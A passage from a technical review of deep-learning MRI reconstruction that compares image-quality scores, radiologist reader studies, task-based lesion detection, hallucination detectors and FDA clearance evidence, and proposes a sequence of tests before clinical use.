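The defences above deal with small perturbations, but the most serious documented failures in ordinary scanning came from unfamiliar data. In *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization*, Wattad, Shor and Bronstein (2025) tried to prepare networks for such data by moving the sampled k-space positions in half of the training examples, either at random or in the direction that most increased the error. They trained a U-Net and a transformer (a network that relates distant parts of the image directly) on fastMRI brain scans, then tested both on M4Raw, a collection of brain scans from a weaker, 0.3 tesla magnet.

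The table shows the average change in PSNR on M4Raw, in dB, compared with undisturbed training.

| Disturbance in training | Transformer, parallel lines | U-Net, parallel lines | Transformer, radial lines | U-Net, radial lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts | +0.04 | −0.46 | +0.01 | +0.57 |
| Worst-case shifts | +0.18 | +0.10 | −0.15 | +0.41 |
| Image noise | −0.36 | −1.50 | −0.13 | +0.58 |

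Wattad and colleagues conclude that disturbed sampling consistently improves transfer, but two of its eight results are negative and four of the gains are below 0.2 dB. The loss on familiar fastMRI scans was also small, at most about half a decibel for these networks. The last row suggests that jittering, a defence against small perturbations, can make a network worse on another scanner. That row tests noise added to the image before simulating the scan, which has much the same effect as jittering.

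Letting training choose the sampling pattern also improved the U-Net's radial results on M4Raw by 4.4 dB. But the chosen pattern was 5.2 dB better on fastMRI too, so it seems to be better in general rather than protective against unfamiliar data. All these experiments merged the coil data into one image and simulated new measurements from it.

A simpler remedy is to train on more kinds of scans. Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, combined 13 raw multi-coil datasets, totalling 413,000 training slices from several makes of scanner. They trained a U-Net, a transformer and an E2E-VarNet at R = 4 and tested them on four other datasets. All three did significantly better on those four datasets than versions trained only on fastMRI knees or brains, and they matched those versions on fastMRI itself.

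On one of the four datasets, CC-359 sagittal (side-view brain images), the E2E-VarNet performed almost as well as a version trained on that dataset. However, its training data included front-view and horizontal slices from CC-359, so only the view was new. Lin and Heckel acknowledge that diverse training often closes only part of the performance gap.

They also found that long training can undo some of the benefit. A U-Net trained on one type of brain scan kept improving slightly on similar scans, but after 15 passes through the data it began to get worse on knee scans. Stopping early barely reduces performance on familiar scans, but it requires test data from other kinds of scans, because scores on familiar ones don't show the problem.

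Lin and Heckel found that networks trained only on brain images without abnormalities reconstructed abnormalities about as well as networks trained on both kinds of image, even when the abnormality covered 1% of the image or less. They used the fastMRI+ labels to select the training images, then measured SSIM inside the labelled abnormalities of other patients. The average SSIM could still be similar if a network occasionally lost a lesion.

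Training on diverse data is the only one of these remedies with evidence of better results on several unfamiliar datasets and no measured loss on familiar ones. But Lin and Heckel did not test their networks with adversarial attacks, so it is unknown whether diverse data also reduces sensitivity to adversarial noise.

### Raw scans and radiologists

Adversarial training, both kinds of smoothing and cyclic correction have been tested against attacks on raw multi-coil patient scans with k-space lines removed after acquisition. The evidence for jittering is weaker and comes from emulated single-coil knee scans. Disturbed sampling has been tested only on simulated measurements.

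No radiologists judged the defended images in these experiments. The closest evidence is from Calivá and colleagues, whose one radiologist saw slight improvements in images from a network trained on small features. So nobody has established whether the blur from adversarial training, which lowers SSIM by 0.05 on clean knee scans, would hide a torn meniscus.

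## What image quality scores and radiologists can detect

SSIM and PSNR measure how closely a reconstruction resembles the image from a full scan. Radiologists' ratings of sharpness or overall quality measure preference. Diagnostic accuracy measures how often a reader correctly decides from the image alone whether a disease is present. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and most robustness studies report only similarity.

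*Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* compares conventional scans of the eye sockets with deep-learning scans accelerated by up to 75% in the same 25 patients. Two neuroradiologists, who did not know which scans were which, mostly rated the deep-learning images as sharper, but their confidence in detecting lesions did not differ significantly. The more experienced of the two preferred the conventional images for detail inside the tissues. Higher sharpness ratings therefore don't establish better diagnosis, and neither would higher confidence, since a reader can be confident and wrong.

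### How little a missing lesion changes PSNR

Suppose a brain scan has 1.5 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), a peak brightness of 1 and a PSNR of 35 dB. Its mean squared error is then 10^(−3.5), or about 0.000316. If a network erases a small lesion and so makes 100 voxels wrong by 0.2 each, the extra squared error is 100 × 0.2² = 4, which is about 0.0000027 per voxel. The new PSNR is

10 log₁₀(1 / (0.0003162 + 0.0000027)) ≈ 34.96 dB

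The missing lesion lowers the score by about 0.04 dB. Adding noise of 0.16% of the peak to every voxel would lower it by the same amount, and no doctor would notice that noise.

This calculation assumes that the new squared error adds to the old, which is true on average if the existing errors in those voxels are unrelated to the lesion. The assumption matters little here, because the drop would be 0.043 dB if all 100 voxels already had an error of typical size in the same direction as the new one, and 0.030 dB if those errors were in the opposite direction.

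The size of the scored region matters much more. If the 100 voxels all lie in one 320-by-320-pixel slice and the researcher scores only that slice, PSNR falls by about 0.5 dB. If the researcher scores only the lesion, PSNR falls from 35 to about 14 dB.

Mai and colleagues give a general formula. If a lesion fills a fraction f of the volume, and the squared error inside it is r times the error elsewhere, PSNR changes by

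10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

Erasing a lacunar infarct of 100 mm³ (about 6 mm across) from the image of a 1.2 to 1.6 litre brain would lower PSNR by 0.027 to 0.036 dB if r = 100. Erasing a 500 mm³ infarct would lower it by about 0.15 dB, and erasing a 5 mm³ microbleed would lower it by less than 0.002 dB. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the value of r is an assumption.

Mai and colleagues say that papers usually report PSNR to two decimal places, so a change of 0.03 dB would appear in the score. Yet they write in their conclusion that the change is too small to show in PSNR as papers usually report it. Even when the change appears, nobody could tell from the score what caused it. PSNR also squares every error, so erasing a bright lesion lowers the score exactly as much as brightening a healthy area by the same amount.

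### What 263 brain MRI studies measured

If PSNR and SSIM cannot reveal a missing lesion by themselves, researchers need to know how well these scores agree with radiologists. Mai and colleagues searched seven databases in July 2026 for studies of accelerated or learned brain MRI and its failures, and included 263 studies from the 27,327 records they found. Of these studies, 84 recorded a pixel-based score and 57 had human readers, but only 18 (6.8%) recorded both on the same data. None reported how well a score's ranking of learned reconstructions matched radiologists' diagnostic judgements.

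The use of readers varied between families of methods. A study can belong to more than one family.

| Family of methods | Studies | Studies with human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing and parallel imaging | 93 | 25.8% |
| Motion correction | 57 | 21.1% |
| Denoising | 30 | 20.0% |
| Super-resolution | 25 | 20.0% |
| Generative networks | 80 | 11.3% |
| Unrolled and other physics-based networks | 37 | 10.8% |
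| Self-supervised networks | 17 | 0% |

Few papers on generative networks, which include diffusion models, had reader studies, although 39% mentioned hallucinations or unstable results, compared with 15% of papers on compressed sensing and parallel imaging. Researchers seem to recognise the risk more often than they test for it. The shortage of reader studies may partly reflect how new generative networks are, because the share of all studies with readers fell from 32% before 2020 to 21% from 2023 onwards.

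Access to data may also contribute. Only 13 of the 263 studies both released their code and used readers. Mai and colleagues suggest that engineers have raw k-space data but few scans with acute disease, whereas hospital researchers have the patients and readers but cannot get the raw data from commercial scanners. They call this a hypothesis because they grouped the journals after the review had begun.

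The counts are lower bounds because Mai and colleagues took most labels from titles, abstracts and index terms. They did not measure how reliable those labels were. They recorded no pixel-based score for 39 of the 57 reader studies, but admit it is implausible that so many went without one. If all 57 had computed a score, the share of studies with both a reader evaluation and a pixel-based score would be 22% instead of 6.8%. They write that correcting the undercount could only widen the gap, but finding more studies with both would narrow it.

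The review also covers only what researchers chose to measure. It gives no estimate of how often a reconstruction erases a lesion.

### The radiologists' rankings in the 2020 fastMRI challenge

The 2020 fastMRI challenge is one of the few studies where scores and radiologists' judgements can be compared on the same learned reconstructions. Muckley and colleagues used SSIM to choose three finalists in each of three tracks: R = 4, R = 8, and transfer to GE and Philips scanners. A neuroradiologist then picked six cases per track, choosing subtler abnormalities for R = 4 and more obvious ones for R = 8. The cases included tumours, strokes and the effects of surgery, although the Philips volunteers had only minor age-related changes.

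Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience ranked the finalists' images for each case by how well they showed the abnormality. They did not know which team produced which image, but they had the full scan for comparison. In the table, a rank of 1 is best.

| Track | Team | Average SSIM | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 4 | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| R = 4 | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
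| R = 4 | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| R = 8 | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
| R = 8 | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| R = 8 | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 |
| Transfer | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| Transfer | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

The finalist with the highest SSIM also received the best average rank in 16 of the 18 cases. A clear lead in SSIM usually went with a better view of the abnormality, but when ATB and Neurospin differed by only 0.001 or 0.002 in SSIM, the radiologists ranked them in the opposite order.

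The radiologists often disagreed with each other. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 1 when all readers give the same ranking, averaged 0.457 at R = 4, 0.386 at R = 8 and 0.781 in the transfer track. Six people ranking three images at random would average about 0.17. The disagreement does not necessarily reflect poor judgement, because when Muckley and colleagues looked again at the disputed cases, they found that the finalists usually showed the main abnormality about equally well.

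The rating method also affects how often radiologists agree. Mai and colleagues cite an experiment with artificially damaged images in which radiologists agreed 70% of the time when they ranked the images, but 25% of the time when they scored each image on a fixed scale.

A harmless difference can lower SSIM. In its challenge entry, the team HungryGrads made the empty background around the head almost completely black, whereas the reference images had noise there. This lowered the entry's SSIM by about 0.3 but had no effect on diagnosis. In the previous year's challenge, one team trained a separate network to put the background noise back.

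Images with false anatomy also received high scores, including those with the false vessels and grooves described earlier. At R = 8, ATB's network blurred the edge of a tumour-like mass and added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Muckley and colleagues knew of no automatic method that could have measured such errors.

The radiologists had the full scan beside them, so they could recognise a false vessel as false. A doctor with only the accelerated scan might not be able to, so the evaluation did not test diagnosis. Because the finalists were chosen by their SSIM scores, the results also cannot show whether radiologists would have preferred an eliminated entry.

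### Asking an observer to find a lesion

Task-based assessment measures how often an observer answers a specific question correctly. The researcher defines a lesion and chooses images with and without it, and the observer rates how likely each image is to contain it. The observer can be a person or a computer program (a "model observer").

Each cut-off for calling an image abnormal results in some share of lesions found and some share of healthy images wrongly flagged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first share against the second for every cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. In a simpler test, the observer sees two images and picks the one with the lesion. The share of correct choices estimates the AUC.

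Herman, Roca and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks*, used this simpler version on fastMRI brain scans. They added a small blurred disc to half of the images, simulated undersampled data from the combined full-scan images, and reconstructed images from that data with a U-Net. Four observers, none of them radiologists, each made 200 choices per setting, knowing that any disc would be in the centre.

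The table gives the results for the U-Net trained on 4,000 images to minimise the mean squared error. The nominal acceleration does not account for the extra lines at the centre of k-space.

| Nominal acceleration | Actual acceleration | SSIM | NRMSE | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 94.5% |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.901 | 0.114 | 92.8% |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.910 | 0.108 | 79.9% |
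| 4 | 3.48 | 0.825 | 0.153 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 4.16 | 0.805 | 0.163 | 67.6% |

When the nominal acceleration rose from 2 to 3, SSIM and NRMSE both improved slightly, but the observers' rate of correct choices fell by 13 percentage points. A researcher who relied on the scores would therefore choose 3 over 2, despite the observers' worse performance. Training the U-Net to maximise SSIM gave a similar pattern.

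Herman and colleagues did not test a classical reconstruction method, so the fall in detection could come from the missing measurements, the U-Net or both. Separating the two requires an estimate of how well any observer could do with the raw data. Suppose a lesion h has a known shape and position on a known background, and each real measurement has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The best possible observer then has

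AUC = Φ(‖Ah‖ / (√2 σ))

where Ah is the change that the lesion makes to the measurements and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ‖Ah‖ equals σ, the AUC is 0.76, and if it is three times σ, the AUC is 0.98. No reconstruction can raise this limit, because an image computed from the measurements contains no further evidence about the patient.

Real lesions vary in position and brains vary in shape, so the limit has no simple formula. In *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods*, Li, Kc and colleagues (2025) estimated it by training a network to detect a blurred spot directly from simulated eight-coil k-space of synthetic brains, which were generated by a diffusion model. As expected, the estimated limit fell as acceleration increased. The estimate may be too low, because a trained network only approximates the best possible observer.

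Li and colleagues then compared U-Net images with zero-filled images. At R = 4, SSIM was 0.970 for the U-Net and 0.676 for zero-filling, but the spot was no easier to detect in the U-Net images. The U-Net's SSIM was still 0.954 at R = 12, although the spot had already disappeared from the example images at R = 4.

Human readers are expensive, so in *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026), Yu, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built a model observer that performs similarly to trained readers. They trained it only on types of signal that a human reader had identified without error, and used it to distinguish a short line from two neighbouring dots in synthetic brains. At an acceleration of 4.9, its AUC was about 25% lower on U-Net images than on full scans for 4 mm signals and 5% lower for 5 mm signals. The U-Net still did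 modestly better than zero-filling on these short signals, so it recovered some useful detail, but less than its higher PSNR and SSIM suggested.

In classical reconstruction, as in deep learning, image similarity scores can improve much more than detection does. *Modeling human observer detection in undersampled magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) reconstruction* (2022), which studies total variation and wavelet penalties, cites earlier experiments in which such penalties greatly improved SSIM and root mean squared error but barely raised a model observer's AUC.

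### Scores restricted to the lesion

An easier alternative is to compute the error only inside a box around a lesion, as Darestani and colleagues did when they compared trained and classical methods on knee scans. This prevents the rest of the image from masking errors there, but a low error does not guarantee that a doctor can recognise the lesion.

Scores from lesion boxes also exclude healthy patients. A network whose reconstructions showed a tear in every meniscus might score well on the torn ones. Task-based assessment would reveal this error, because false alarms on healthy images lower the AUC.

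A detection task tests only for the lesion the researcher chose, so a network could pass a test that uses a 5 mm spot and still add a false blood vessel to the image. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that hallucinations are varied and often unpredictable, so a fixed set of tasks cannot cover them all.

### Uncertainty maps

Another approach is to warn the doctor about the least reliable parts of an image. A diffusion model can produce many images from the same measurements, and their standard deviation at each pixel gives an uncertainty map. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) suggests that such maps, or maps of suspected hallucinations, could help doctors interpret the images.

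Mai and colleagues point out that a model may be most confident exactly where it has removed a lesion. Suppose that only one training patient in 1,000 has a lesion at a certain spot, and that the new patient's measurements are ten times as likely with a lesion there as without one. The probability of a lesion is then still only about 1%, so about one in 100 sampled images will show it. If the lesion changes the brightness by 0.2, the standard deviation at that spot is

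0.2 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.02

This is about the size of the ordinary error in a 35 dB image, so the spot would hardly stand out on the map. The model's calculation is correct, because 99 out of 100 such patients have no lesion. But the remaining patient does have one, and gets a clean image and no warning. On an unfamiliar scanner, the probabilities may also be wrong.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) shows how a real detail can disappear in this way. It adds details from a brain MRI dataset to a brain image, then reconstructs the image from simulated measurements. The reconstruction method treats the small change in the measurements as noise and returns nearly the same image as it would without the detail.

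### Hallucination detectors

Detectors are designed to mark false or missing structures directly. The failed test by Buğday and colleagues suggests that whole-image scores are a poor basis for detection, so newer detectors compare small patches of the image.

The sFRC method of Kc and colleagues, who also worked at the FDA, compares each patch with the same patch of the full scan at every spatial frequency. For a ring of frequencies q, it computes

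FRC(q) = Σ f₁f₂* / √(Σ|f₁|² Σ|f₂|²)

where f₁ and f₂ are the Fourier coefficients of the two patches and * is the complex conjugate. A value near 1 means that the patches contain the same structure at that scale. The value normally falls at high frequencies, where noise dominates, so the software marks a patch only if the value falls too early. For MRI, Kc and colleagues used patches of 48 by 48 pixels and marked those where the value fell below 0.75 before a frequency of 0.16 cycles per pixel.

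They tested the method on five simulated single-coil brain scans of children at R = 3, reconstructed by a U-Net trained on adults. They used one scan to choose settings that made the marked patches overlap with the null-space and error maps of Bhadra and colleagues, and tested on the other four. Agreement with those maps is therefore partly a result of how they chose the settings. The method also marked patches in images reconstructed with total variation. Like the null-space map, it needs a reference image, so developers can use it to test a network but not to check a new patient's scan.

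A detector that works without a full scan has to learn from examples of hallucinations, which are hard to label. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to mark false structures in 50 images, and the experts agreed poorly (Cohen's kappa was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers therefore made their own examples. They blurred and shrank healthy brain images to imitate scans from a weak magnet, then restored them with a diffusion model. They steered the model away from the original images in one to three small patches per image.

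This gave 4,350 images from 1,450 brain slices. Each slice has one ordinary restoration, one with false structures that contradict the degraded input, and one with false structures that fit it. Kim and colleagues used the images to test existing scores, a new score called SHAFE, and a detector that needs no reference image. SHAFE compares features from a pretrained network patch by patch and gives most weight to the largest differences. The last column of the table shows results for 300 real outputs from three image-enhancement networks.

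| Score or detector | AUC, contradicts the input | AUC, fits the input | AUC, real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| SSIM at several scales | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| SHAFE (DINOv3 version) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Detector without a reference | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

PSNR and SSIM mostly performed close to chance. Multi-scale SSIM did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.21, which means that the image with the false structure received the better score in about 79% of comparisons. A developer who used that score to choose between restorations would tend to choose the ones with false structure.

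The detector's results are less certain. Kim and colleagues report training it on all 4,350 images but also testing it on 702 held-out ones, so it is unclear whether the two sets overlapped. People labeled the real outputs, and the poor agreement between the two experts suggests that such labels are unreliable.

HalluGen can test whether a score or detector responds to a false structure of known size and position in a healthy adult brain. Because the researchers inserted these structures, it cannot measure how often networks produce them. It includes no patients with disease, so it cannot test whether a detector flags a missing lesion. Its images were made by blurring and shrinking, which cause different errors from gaps in k-space, so a detector would need new tests on raw multi-coil scans.

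Even if the AUC of 0.73 held for such scans, it would be too low for a routine alarm. A detector at that level might flag two thirds of the images that contain false structures, but also a third of the good ones. If one image in 100 contained a false structure, about 98% of the flagged images would be good.

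## Tests needed before clinical use

A test programme has to support a claim that names the product, the body part, the acceleration (R), the diagnostic task and the scan that the product replaces. For example, a manufacturer might claim that radiologists who use product X at R = 4 on a 3 tesla scanner detect meniscal tears in adults as well as they do with the hospital's present scan at R = 2, within a stated margin. Nobody can show that learned MRI reconstruction is safe in general, because the same network may preserve a tear at R = 4 and lose it at R = 8.

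The same product can pass or fail a test depending on which scan it replaces. In June, the FDA (2025) cleared GE's Sonic DL, which reconstructs three-dimensional scans at accelerations of up to 12. In GE's tests of faint objects, Sonic DL at an acceleration of 8 performed about as well as parallel imaging (the family of methods that includes SENSE and GRAPPA) at 4. On this evidence, a hospital that uses parallel imaging at 4 could switch to Sonic DL at 8 without making faint lesions harder to find, but one that uses parallel imaging at 2 might start to miss some if it made the same switch. For brain scans, GE recommends accelerations of 4 to 6 on 1.5-tesla magnets and 8 to 10 on 7-tesla magnets, so a single product needs several performance claims.

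### Reader studies of the knee

The strongest clinical evidence comes from knee scans. Radiologists sometimes disagree even about the same images, so an interchangeability study measures how much more often they disagree when one reads the new images instead of the standard ones.

In *Using Deep Learning to Accelerate Knee MRI at 3 T* (2020), Recht, Zbontar and colleagues ran such a study on data from 108 patients. They deleted measurements to reach a net acceleration of 3.49 and reconstructed the images with a variational network. Six readers then looked for internal damage to the knee in these images and in the hospital's usual images, which had an acceleration of about 2. For any feature, swapping one kind of image for the other would produce discordant opinions at most 4% of the time. All six preferred the quality of the network's images.

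This was a retrospective test, so it left out the effects of actually scanning faster. *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI* (2023), led by Patricia Johnson of NYU Langone, included them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, 170 patients had a conventional accelerated scan followed by a faster one that the network reconstructed. Six musculoskeletal radiologists rated the likelihood of meniscal tears, ligament tears, and bone marrow and cartilage abnormalities on a four-point scale. They found the two kinds of image diagnostically equivalent, although the faster scan took little more than half the time.

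The result covers one network, trained on 298 knee examinations at 3 tesla and tested at roughly fourfold acceleration. In CAI2R's *Patricia Johnson on Deep Learning MRI Aesthetics and Building Confidence*, Johnson explains that no knee in the training data contained metal, so traditional reconstruction would probably be better for patients with implants. Johnson also doubts that scans at tenfold acceleration could ever show small meniscal tears, because they collect too little data.

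According to the interview, the researchers added a little noise to the deep-learning images in both studies because radiologists had found them too smooth. After that, the radiologists often couldn't tell the two kinds of image apart. Adding noise helps keep a comparison blind, but it can also make radiologists more confident without restoring any missing detail.

Both studies compared radiologists' opinions of two scans, which cannot reveal lesions that both scans miss. A study listed by Stanford Health Care checked the scans independently against arthroscopy, in which a surgeon looks inside the joint with a camera. Conventional MRI detected 33% of the mildest cartilage lesions, and a fast scan enhanced by deep learning detected 23%. The difference was not statistically significant, but both scans missed most of these lesions.

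There is less evidence from several manufacturers' scanners. In *Highly accelerated knee magnetic resonance imaging using deep neural network (DNN)–based reconstruction*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) tested commercial software on three 3 tesla scanners with three radiologists and 45 people, or only 15 people per scanner if they were split evenly. Mai and colleagues describe a larger prospective trial at several centres, but it tested software that enhances finished brain images, not reconstruction from incomplete k-space, and several of its authors worked for the vendor.

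Some more recent knee studies compare different patients rather than two scans of the same patient. In *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla*, which covers patients scanned between January 2024 and mid-2025, scanner availability mainly determined whether outpatients had a deep-learning or standard scan, while most inpatients had the standard one. Researchers can use this design to compare scan times and average image quality, but not to tell whether a deep-learning scan failed to show a tear that the standard scan would have shown in the same knee.

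Reader studies also have common weaknesses. Mai and colleagues reviewed 57 brain reader studies and rated only 15 as having a low risk of bias in patient selection. They rated 26 as having a low risk of bias in the reference standard. In some of the other 31, the images being compared were also used to decide which lesions were real, so a lesion missing from all of them could not be counted as a miss.

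### What trials of this size can miss

Suppose a network loses a visible tear in a fraction p of the patients who have one. The probability that it loses none in n independent patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

| Patients with the lesion, none of them lost | 95% upper limit on the rate of lost lesions |
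|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 108 | 2.7% |
| 170 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The two knee studies had 108 and 170 patients, but not every patient had every kind of lesion. If 20 of the 170 had a particular ligament tear and a network preserved all 20 tears, its true loss rate for that tear could still be as high as 14%. fastMRI+ has three severe sprains of the posterior cruciate ligament, and a network could preserve all three but still lose most such sprains in future patients.

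A trial needs many independent cases to detect rare reconstruction failures. If a network failed to show one tear in 1,000, a trial of 170 torn knees would have an 84% chance of including no such failure. Adding readers does not add cases. Six radiologists who each read 170 examinations produce 1,020 readings of the same 170 reconstructions. Several slices from one knee are not independent cases either.

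Equal average accuracy can also hide lesions that the old scan would find but the new one misses. If 100 patients have a tear and each scan misses ten of them, both scans have a sensitivity of 90%. But if the scans miss entirely different patients, ten people lose a diagnosis that the old scan would have given them, and ten others gain one. A trial should therefore report the disagreements in both directions, separately for each type of lesion. For accelerated knee MRI, the evidence is better for tears of the medial meniscus than for tears of the lateral one.

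### What regulators require

GE, Philips and Siemens have brought learned reconstruction to the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer must show that the new product is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one, called the predicate. This does not always require a clinical trial. When the FDA (2025) cleared Philips's SmartSpeed Precise in June, Philips stated that nothing about the technology required clinical testing. The FDA (2026) cleared new software for Siemens's MAGNETOM Flow scanners in July based on technical tests and sample clinical images, with no additional clinical tests.

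The predicate is often the manufacturer's own earlier version. In the Siemens case, the FDA had cleared that version seven months before. Small losses in lesion detection could therefore build up across versions. If five successive versions each detected two percentage points fewer lesions than the last, and each test was too small to show the drop, the fifth would be ten points worse than the original. Repeating the comparison with the conventional scan would reveal the accumulated loss.

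After clearance, manufacturers must report adverse events and review design changes, some of which need a new 510(k). Mai and colleagues also cite guiding principles from the FDA, Health Canada and the UK regulator MHRA, under which test data should represent the intended patients and be independent of the training data.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence appropriate to a device's intended purpose, and the AI Act sets accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems. Mai and colleagues note that neither these laws nor the guiding principles specify an image quality score. Article 15 of the AI Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter and requires providers, where appropriate, to guard against inputs that outsiders design to mislead a system. It does not prescribe a test for MRI reconstruction. The Act's obligations for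 AI in medical devices begin in August 2027 at the earliest.

### What public clearance summaries report

With each clearance, the FDA publishes a summary written by the manufacturer. The table compares four of these summaries. The FDA (2025) cleared the last product, a new version of GE's AIR Recon DL for diffusion-weighted and similar scans, in December.

| Product | Inserted objects | Unfamiliar scans | Adversarial test | Radiologists |
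|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonic DL (GE) | yes, in scans of several body parts | several anatomies, contrasts and field strengths | none reported | three in each of two studies |
| SmartSpeed Precise (Philips) | none reported | none reported | none reported | several, number not given |
| Deep Resolve on MAGNETOM Flow (Siemens) | none reported | new types of scan sequence | none reported | no additional clinical tests |
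| AIR Recon DL (GE) | yes, in four brain scans | none reported | none reported | one |

None of the four summaries reports an adversarial test. The summaries are short, so the manufacturers may have run tests they did not publish.

Sonic DL has the most relevant published tests. GE inserted previously unseen data into scans, varied its brightness and position, and concluded that the risk of hallucination was low. The summary doesn't include the number of cases or the criterion for success. GE also used a trained network as a model observer, a method that Mai and colleagues found in none of the 263 brain studies they reviewed. Faint objects became harder to detect as acceleration increased, but Sonic DL still scored at least 30 dB in PSNR and 0.8 in SSIM at every acceleration, so checking those two thresholds alone would not have revealed the decline.

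In GE's main reader study, three radiologists assessed 120 image series from 48 patients and six healthy volunteers. Their comments on abnormalities agreed with those for GE's conventional reconstruction, but the summary gives no rate of disagreement. Even if the network had lost no lesion in any of the 48 patients, the upper confidence limit on the proportion of patients with a lost lesion would still be about 6%. The study covered the brain, spine and limbs of participants aged 11 to 80. The clearance covers all ages and all anatomies. GE checked other anatomies, including the breast and liver, in supplementary tests. GE also warns that very high accelerations may make small, faint lesions harder to detect.

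GE tested AIR Recon DL by measuring how clearly small synthetic objects stood out in four diffusion-weighted brain scans. The objects' contrast hardly changed, and they stood out more clearly because the noise fell. This shows that the software preserved objects in known positions, but the test would not reveal false structures elsewhere. One radiologist then judged 34 datasets, five of them of the brain. The summary lists cancers and other conditions among the cases but no strokes, although doctors rely on diffusion-weighted images to identify recent strokes.

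Siemens tested its existing Deep Resolve Boost network on more than 1,300 slices from new types of sequence and reported better PSNR and SSIM than GRAPPA. Siemens had added noise to some of the network's training data, which resembles jittering. This is a useful test of distribution shift, but the scores cannot show whether small lesions survived. For another Siemens product, Deep Resolve Swift Brain, a summary republished by the medical-software company Innolitics reports that visual inspection detected potential artefacts that the scores captured poorly.

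Some hospitals may also process an image with two networks in a row. Hall (2026) reports that the FDA has cleared SwiftMR, which reduces noise in finished images, for use with scanner manufacturers' own learned reconstruction. According to Innolitics (2026), one criterion in SwiftMR's validation was a rise of at least 40% in the signal-to-noise ratio for at least 90% of the dataset. Software that smoothed away a faint lesion along with the noise could meet that criterion. A safety claim should cover the whole chain, because the second network might sharpen a false structure that the first one created.

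### The five requirements of Mai and colleagues

Mai and colleagues derive five requirements from their review. Their labels R1 to R5 have nothing to do with the acceleration factor.

| Requirement | What it demands | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| R1, focal task-based measurement | a measure for a region of interest or an observer's task alongside every global score | well supported, but the test also needs healthy cases to reveal false alarms |
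| R2, paired metric-reader reporting | a comparison with readers on the same data for any claim that a score is valid | necessary if a score replaces readers, less important if readers test the product directly |
| R3, reference-independent validity | results that remain interpretable without an aligned, artefact-free reference image | essential for prospective scans, but surgery or follow-up must then supply the truth |
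| R4, robustness under acquisition shift as a primary outcome | results on changed scanning conditions as a main finding instead of a caveat | supported by the strongest evidence of failure in ordinary use |
| R5, hallucination-specific detection | checks on the image itself, because agreement with the measurements cannot reveal changes in the null space | sound in principle, but no detector is yet reliable enough for routine alarms |

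The test data must contain the disease that the reconstruction might erase. Public raw data do not yet meet this requirement for acute stroke. Mai and colleagues argue that a suitable dataset would also need a licence that lets other researchers use it.

R4 addresses a neglected problem. Mai and colleagues found that 76 of the 263 studies raised robustness or distribution shift as a concern, almost always in the discussion rather than as a planned outcome. Manufacturers cannot test every possible change, so the claim has to list the scanners, coils and settings it covers.

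The five requirements do not include adversarial tests, a comparison with the conventional scan that a product replaces, a minimum number of patients, or monitoring after release. A product could meet all five and still be worse than the scan it replaces, as long as its developers measured and reported this properly.

### A sequence of tests

The tests below run from cheap ones on stored data to expensive ones on patients. "Margin" means the largest loss of accuracy that doctors would accept in return for a faster scan. They should set it before testing begins. Steps marked as inferences follow from the evidence, but none of the cited works lists them as requirements for clinical use.

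| Step | Purpose | Pass criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw multi-coil data | test the product on the kind of data it will receive | lesion detection within the margin of the replaced scan | evidence from fastMRI and from processed public data; criterion is an inference |
| 2. Equal attacks on the learned method and its classical comparator | find weaknesses that the classical method lacks | no greater damage to lesions at any tested noise level, or a full investigation in step 3 | published attacks on both kinds of method; use before release is an inference |
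| 3. Random noise of equal size | estimate how often such damage would arise by chance | no lost or false structure in 3,000 draws per selected scan | inference |
| 4. Lesion-targeted tests | find the smallest lesions that survive and check healthy scans for false ones | detection and false alarms within the margin for every claimed lesion type and size | R1 and R5; criterion is an inference |
| 5. Scanner and motion changes | find the conditions under which the product fails | every supported condition passes separately, and the software refuses the others | R4; refusal is an inference |
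| 6. Prospective reader study | test diagnosis on scans that are actually faster | the 95% upper limit on lost findings is below the margin | the knee studies; separate limits for each lesion type are an inference |
| 7. Monitoring after release | find rare failures and the effects of updates | the upper limit stays below the margin, and each update repeats the relevant tests | FDA duties on adverse events and design changes; active sampling is an inference |

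Steps 1 to 5 usually need the manufacturer's help, and Mai and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot audit a product without an open interface for raw data. A regulator could instead ask the manufacturer to run a test designed by an independent laboratory, on scans the manufacturer has not seen.

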